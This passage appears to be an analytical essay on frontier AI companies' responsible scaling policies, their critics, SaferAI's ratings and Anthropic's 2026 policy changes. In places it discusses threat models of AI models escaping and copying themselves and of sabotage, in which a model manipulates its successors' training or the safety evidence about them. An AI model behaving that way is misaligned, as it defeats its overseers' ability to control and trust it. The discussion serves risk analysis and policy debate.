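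Karnofsky had hoped that governments would treat company practice as a minimum if they turned out to care about AI risk, and thought it might be the best anyone could get if they did not. By 2026 he had concluded that it is much easier for a law to require something developers already do than something none of them does. In his experience, policymakers cared enormously about whether a safety measure would slow the industry down.

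If he is right, RSPs help to pass laws that require measures companies can easily adopt, but help much less to pass a law that would make companies stop. Companies had already written frameworks and run tests, so legislators could require both without much resistance. No company had paused for long because of its policy. Karnofsky now wants companies to adopt more measures that reduce risk without slowing them down, so that regulation can require those later too. This is a reasonable way to get better classifiers and risk reports, but people who want a law that slows AI development will have to pursue it some other way.

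### Anthropic's requests in 2026

Four months after dropping its own pause commitment, Anthropic began asking for a law that would let the government block the release of models whose risks it found unacceptable. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that transparency was no longer enough and that the government should regulate advanced models much as it regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test models above a set amount of computing power for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that the proposals went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

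Amodei attributed the change mainly to the models' new capabilities. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to a limited group earlier that year, had shown that AI posed serious risks to cybersecurity, and he thought this had made policymakers more open to action. By his account, this demonstration of danger influenced Anthropic's position more than its thresholds had in three years.

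In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly. He proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and that the United States seek coordination with China. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. By the end of November, Amodei could point to a White House accord that advocated, but did not require, similar steps across the industry.

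In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology, sees the September plan as an industry trying to write its own rules. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that Amodei calls only for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring rivals to adopt tests it already runs. Amodei had compared the embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators without that backing either to take jobs at the companies they monitor or to be outmatched.

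In his essay of 30 November, Amodei answers part of this criticism by calling for a law. He sets out five principles: risk assessments whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, mandatory outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and rules to control the pace of frontier development. In June he had wanted the government to be able to block releases, and by November he wanted it to be able to block internal use and training too.

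Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the next generation, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait on itself. In this case, at least, Amodei wants the law to require a wait several times longer than the one his company has taken on voluntarily, which one would not expect from Karpf's account.

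The fifth principle would block the training or use of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. It would make the basic structure of an RSP a legal requirement for every frontier company. Hubinger had wanted voluntary commitments to lead to this kind of law. Amodei still rejects a general pause, and his principles are only proposals.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and campaigns to slow it, replied the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the risk assessments, the testing, the evaluators and the power to block models, but calls the essay a step that does not go far enough. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States would probably need an international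 agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. It would resume only if negotiation failed, and then as slowly as it could without losing to China.

Lifland also estimates how much Amodei's proposals would slow AI development. His group generously assumes that the 60-to-90-day wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. In their model, this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if maintained throughout, would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues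 in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. These figures are medians from very wide distributions, and they depend heavily on the group's assumptions about how AI speeds up its own development.

He would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research than rely on capability thresholds. Thresholds require someone to judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and he does not think the science of risk assessment is advanced enough yet to make such judgements without constant dispute. Anthropic's tests for biological risk were inconclusive, which supports his view.

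Congress could still turn a modest standard into a limit by passing a federal law that prevents states from going further. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that states have led AI regulation so far and that calls for new restrictions are building as the balance of power in Washington shifts. Amodei argues that any federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's own standards woefully inadequate but agrees with Amodei on both points. He would let Congress override state laws on frontier safety only on matters that a federal law already covers.

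## What the policies tell policymakers about safety

A lawmaker who copies a company's policy, or decides that it is good enough, needs to know how much risk would remain if the company followed it fully. Campos, posting as simeon_c, argued in October 2023 that nobody could determine this from the RSPs, and that their wording made the danger sound better understood than it was. Even a policy without a "white knight clause" could mislead people this way.

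### What Campos thought was missing

Campos disliked the name "responsible scaling policy" because it implies that a company has already decided to scale. Habryka made a similar complaint in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* and added that the name assumes responsible scaling is possible. Greenblatt agreed that the name was misleading but was not sure that this mattered much. OpenAI and Google DeepMind chose other names for their policies, while Anthropic has kept the original.

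Campos also objected to Anthropic's use of "speculative" for misalignment risks, which come from models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic had given only about three lines of argument for thinking these risks unlikely in the next generation of models. The company now takes them more seriously. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a threshold for models that could carry out sabotage and so make a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety. The change doesn't prove that the risk was high in 2023, but a policymaker who took "speculative" to mean remote would have been badly prepared for the next three years.

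Campos's main objection was that the policies used capability thresholds where they needed risk thresholds. A risk threshold sets a maximum for the probability and severity of harm, for example a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity. ARC Evals had said it would be a warning sign if a model could make most people with a life sciences degree about as good at developing bioweapons as specialists with PhDs. Campos asked why it should be most of them, since without a risk threshold nobody can tell whether it would be acceptable for a model to do this for only 10%.

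Nuclear regulators set numerical limits on risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designs to have a theoretical core damage frequency of no more than once in 10,000 years. Campos accepted that engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands a large language model, but thought this called for more caution with AI. He wrote that, in risk management, being unable to show that a risk is acceptably low counts as a failure.

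Anthropic has been in roughly this position over biological weapons since May 2025. By Campos's standard, a company in that position has not earned the right to continue. Karnofsky concludes instead from the same uncertainty that a company that stopped on such evidence would persuade nobody else to stop.

Finally, Campos found no process in the policies for discovering risks that nobody had yet listed. Capability tests can track a danger once someone has thought of it, but he pointed out that the engineers at Chernobyl had not believed their accident was possible. He also thought the policies overlooked dangers that might come from a combination of capabilities.

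### The comparison with ISO 31000

Campos compared ARC Evals' outline of an RSP with ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general guide to risk management, to show that other industries already had better tools.

| Part of an RSP, according to ARC Evals | Nearest step in ISO 31000 | What Campos found missing from RSPs |
|---|---|---|
| Limits: which capabilities would make further scaling unsafe | Risk criteria: how much risk the organisation may take, and how it will measure likelihood and consequences | A likelihood for the harm, and an argument that models which pass the tests are safe |
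| Protections and evaluation: what safeguards are needed, and how to catch warning signs | Risk analysis and evaluation: estimating the risk and comparing it with the criteria | An estimate of the level of risk, and a systematic search for risks |
| Response: whether the company is ready to pause | Risk treatment: avoiding, reducing, sharing or knowingly keeping a risk | A stated level that the safeguards must bring the risk below |
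| Accountability: how outsiders can check and criticise | Monitoring, review and reporting | Reports to the people exposed before the company takes the risk, as well as afterwards |

The comparison is useful, but it makes ISO 31000 look stronger than it is. Campos himself reported that most people working on European standards consider it weak, and that risk managers in fields such as medical devices consider it extremely weak. The standard also lets an organisation choose its own criteria, and it includes increasing a risk to pursue an opportunity among the ways to treat that risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) avoids the standard's term "risk treatment" because the term covers accepting a risk or transferring it to someone else.

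A company could follow ISO 31000, declare a 5% annual chance of catastrophe acceptable, and continue its work. If the company published the figure, everyone else could object to it, which is an advantage over an RSP.

### How much "unlikely" leaves open

Anthropic wrote in its first policy that an ASL-3 model would not pose a risk of escaping and copying itself, because it was "unlikely" to survive in the real world and "unlikely" to overcome even simple security measures. Campos asked whether "unlikely" meant 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. He doubted that Anthropic's staff could show that the chance was below 1 in 1,000, and he found the two higher figures alarming.

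The difference grows with the number of developers and years. Suppose five developers each run one such system for three years, and each system has the same independent chance *p* of escaping each year. There are then 15 chances for an escape, and the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>15</sup>. That is about 79% if *p* is 1 in 10, 14% if it is 1 in 100, and 1.5% if it is 1 in 1,000.

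These numbers are illustrative and do not estimate the real risk. Real systems have much in common, so their failures would probably not be independent. For the same annual risk, at least one escape would then be less likely than the calculation suggests, but several escapes together would be more likely. Still, a policymaker who read only "unlikely" could have had any of the three figures in mind.

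### What he wanted companies to do instead

Campos proposed renaming RSPs "Voluntary Safety Commitments". In each document, the company would begin by explaining that it had made these promises alone, in the middle of a race, and could not show that they were enough to manage catastrophic risk. It would also state that governments should not adopt the document as policy. In a separate document, the company would set out what it thought would be sufficient, as a basis for regulation. He suggested that companies also promise to follow those stricter measures if every other large developer did the same, enforcement was reliable, and the government approved the arrangement under antitrust law.

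He also wanted independent forecasters, risk managers and AI specialists to estimate the annual chance that a particular state, such as China or Russia, would steal an ASL-3 system, and the chance that the stolen system would then leak or help someone build a biological weapon. They would publish their methods and results.

Campos had already informally polled forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew, who were likely to share his concerns, on the annual probability that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction. Some of their estimates were above 1%, and the highest was 5%. The absence of such a disaster since Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards is weak evidence against even a 5% annual risk, because the period is so short. Saying much more would require a proper assessment of the kind he proposed.

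Hubinger conceded that the policies were insufficient but replied that early rules would make better ones easier to pass. That depends on lawmakers realising that the first rules are inadequate. Campos expected them to struggle to tell an ambitious RSP from a weak one, because the difference lay in details that nobody had quantified. He thought they would choose the weak one because it appeared to offer safety without slowing progress. The votes in California and New York to ban dangerous releases are evidence against the most pessimistic version of his forecast.

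### The ideal policy and the actual one

Supporters could also mislead policymakers by describing what an RSP might become. Habryka complained that people confused Anthropic's policy, the only real example at the time, with ARC Evals' idea of a good one. Campos thought this protected weak policies from criticism, because a defender could always point to the ambitious version the framework allowed. A commenter on Hubinger's post feared that policymakers would be confused in the same way. Hubinger answered that he had described how things could go well because people need a clear picture of success to work towards it, and that he had also listed ways it could fail.

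In his dialogue with Habryka, Greenblatt, who broadly supported RSPs, called Anthropic's policy basically an IOU on the most important questions because it deferred the requirements for ASL-4. He gave about a 60% chance that Anthropic would produce evaluations and some specific safeguards for ASL-4 within two years, provided its models had not reached ASL-3 by then. Habryka worried about the other 40%, in which Anthropic would have used the policy to win the support of leading people in AI safety without ever providing the promised details. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards before the two years were up, and it never fully specified ASL-4.

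The two also disagreed about how much the tests could reveal. Habryka said that RSPs made it sound as if people had "a great handle on when AGI will become dangerous", meaning AI that can do most of what humans can. Greenblatt thought evaluators could probably detect when the risk of existential catastrophe rose above 1%, though 0.1% might be harder. Habryka replied that this might work for a system chosen at random, but not for one whose developer had every incentive to get it past the test. Greenblatt agreed that deciding when a company may safely resume scaling is very tricky. A conditional pause depends on that decision, but a policymaker could easily miss how unsure its supporters were about it.

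Campos expected defenders to excuse a weak policy as a first version, and he asked for an example of such a framework, in any industry, that had improved substantially within five years. He wrote that in aviation this took decades and many crashes. Karnofsky answered that companies often revise their policies much faster than industries revise their standards. He was right about the speed. Anthropic published four revisions between October 2024 and February 2026, but not all of them made the policy stricter. The October 2024 revision, for example, added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but it also allowed six months between some evaluations instead of three. Reaching the old threshold for self-replication would no longer automatically require stronger safeguards, but would lead to more testing and preparation.

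### Whether supporters hid what they believed

That autumn, Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author identified only as Gabe made a harsher accusation in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They claimed that many people in AI safety privately believed a saner world would stop all progress towards AGI, but were much louder in their support for RSPs. They called this lying because it predictably led others to believe something false. When they argued for a stop, they wrote, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed and that there was an acceptable way to keep scaling.

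Several commenters rejected the word. One compared RSP supporters to someone who wants a $20 minimum wage but campaigns for $15 because it is more likely to pass, which is dishonest only if that person hides the preference for $20. Another suggested that many supporters did not think progress should stop. A third, more sympathetic to the essay, recalled the US Senate hearing of May 2023, when a senator asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about his earlier warning that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. The senator turned the question to jobs, and Altman talked about jobs. When pressed for his worst fears, he spoke of "significant harm to the world". Altman was not defending an RSP, but the exchange shows how a legislator can miss the scale of a witness's concern.

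Leahy and Gabe wrote that anyone could prove them wrong by stating the belief publicly. Karnofsky stated it in *We're Not Ready*. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similar, at 10% to 90% if companies developed such systems soon and on roughly the current course. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation, on more capable models, the most useful hardware and important advances in algorithms. The pause might last for decades, with occasional small steps forward.

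He still backed RSPs because he thought campaigning for that pause might produce a partial one instead. If governments limited large training runs but not better algorithms or more hardware, for example, development might leap ahead once the limits ended. He did think one partial pause, a US law against training models larger than the best of the day, would probably be good. He also addressed the danger that governments would settle for RSPs, writing that regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves.

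This answers the charge of dishonesty against Karnofsky himself. Campos, however, asked him to put a similar statement at the top of ARC Evals' introduction to RSPs, where policymakers would be more likely to see it. Karnofsky pointed to edits the group had made, chiefly a footnote. Campos also asked why he had called RSPs a "robustly good compromise" with people who held different views, when the more worried side had objected so strongly. Karnofsky confirmed that he meant a compromise with people who wanted less caution than he did, which he thought was the most likely way to make progress. Anyone who took the phrase to mean that both sides of the AI safety debate had accepted RSPs would have been mistaken.

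### SaferAI's alternative and its ratings

SaferAI developed Campos's criticism into a full alternative. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) start with a risk threshold, which they call a risk tolerance. They then use step-by-step descriptions of how harm could occur to translate this tolerance into pairs of measurable limits. If an AI model reaches a set score on a dangerous task, its safeguards must reach a corresponding level of effectiveness. This is an if-then commitment, for which they cite Karnofsky, but the level of each trigger must follow from a stated maximum risk. Because few safeguards exist against the worst risks, they expect that developers will have to stay within that maximum mainly by limiting capabilities.

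The framework also requires testers to look for dangers outside any set list. For instance, a model that learned little about biological weapons in training might still help with them if a user gives it a large amount of technical material to read. Campos and colleagues address the weakness in ISO 31000 by proposing that regulators set the acceptable level of risk through a democratic process. They cite the US Federal Aviation Administration, which allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Until AI has such a regulator, they want companies to publish their own limits and consult the public about them.

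SaferAI then used the framework to grade companies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 policies on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best policy on each criterion would have scored 51%. No company defined its acceptable risk in terms of both probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not give the probability it would accept. No company scored above 10% for a process to find new kinds of risk.

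Two of Campos's complaints from 2023 therefore still applied across the industry. The scores do not independently confirm those complaints, though, because SaferAI took the criteria from its own framework and describes them as an aspiration. The scores also measure companies' written policies rather than their conduct. xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its policy but removed them from the final version. By then, its Grok 4 model had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the policies work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

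Their score for Anthropic is for version 2.2 and does not cover the changes in version 3.0. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published five months after those changes, gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework, the highest grade among nine companies. OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C.

### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

The version of Anthropic's policy that removed its pause commitment also included much of what Campos had asked for. Anthropic now sets out its thresholds in a table, with its own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. It explains that it cannot promise to follow the industry recommendations unilaterally. This section remains in version 3.4.

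The table shows some large gaps between plans and industry recommendations. For models that could help experts create weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes such as COVID-19, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, study the most worrying routes to such weapons, and advise policymakers. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the research institute RAND.

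Campos had wanted companies to separate what they would do from what would be enough, and to offer only the second as a basis for law. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky describes the industry recommendations similarly, as rules he would be willing to see governments enforce if the political will appeared. He compares them to the US system for approving medicines, in which a company has to make the case that its product is safe. But Campos wanted Anthropic to admit that its promises were insufficient, not to promise less, and it could have admitted this while keeping its commitment to pause.

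The new version also lacks a risk threshold. The recommendations aim to keep catastrophic risk "reliably low" without giving a probability, and they require a "strong argument" without defining one. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would prefer that outside bodies judge whether each developer's argument is adequate. Until such bodies exist, policymakers cannot tell from the policy whether "low" means 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.

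Karnofsky thought regulators might dismiss the recommendations as empty talk, since the company proposing them would not follow them alone, or might conclude from the change that companies cannot keep the risk low without regulation. He considered both views mostly true and did not want to keep the old policy just to hide that. Williams and Freund also think being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company will not follow, but they worry that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.
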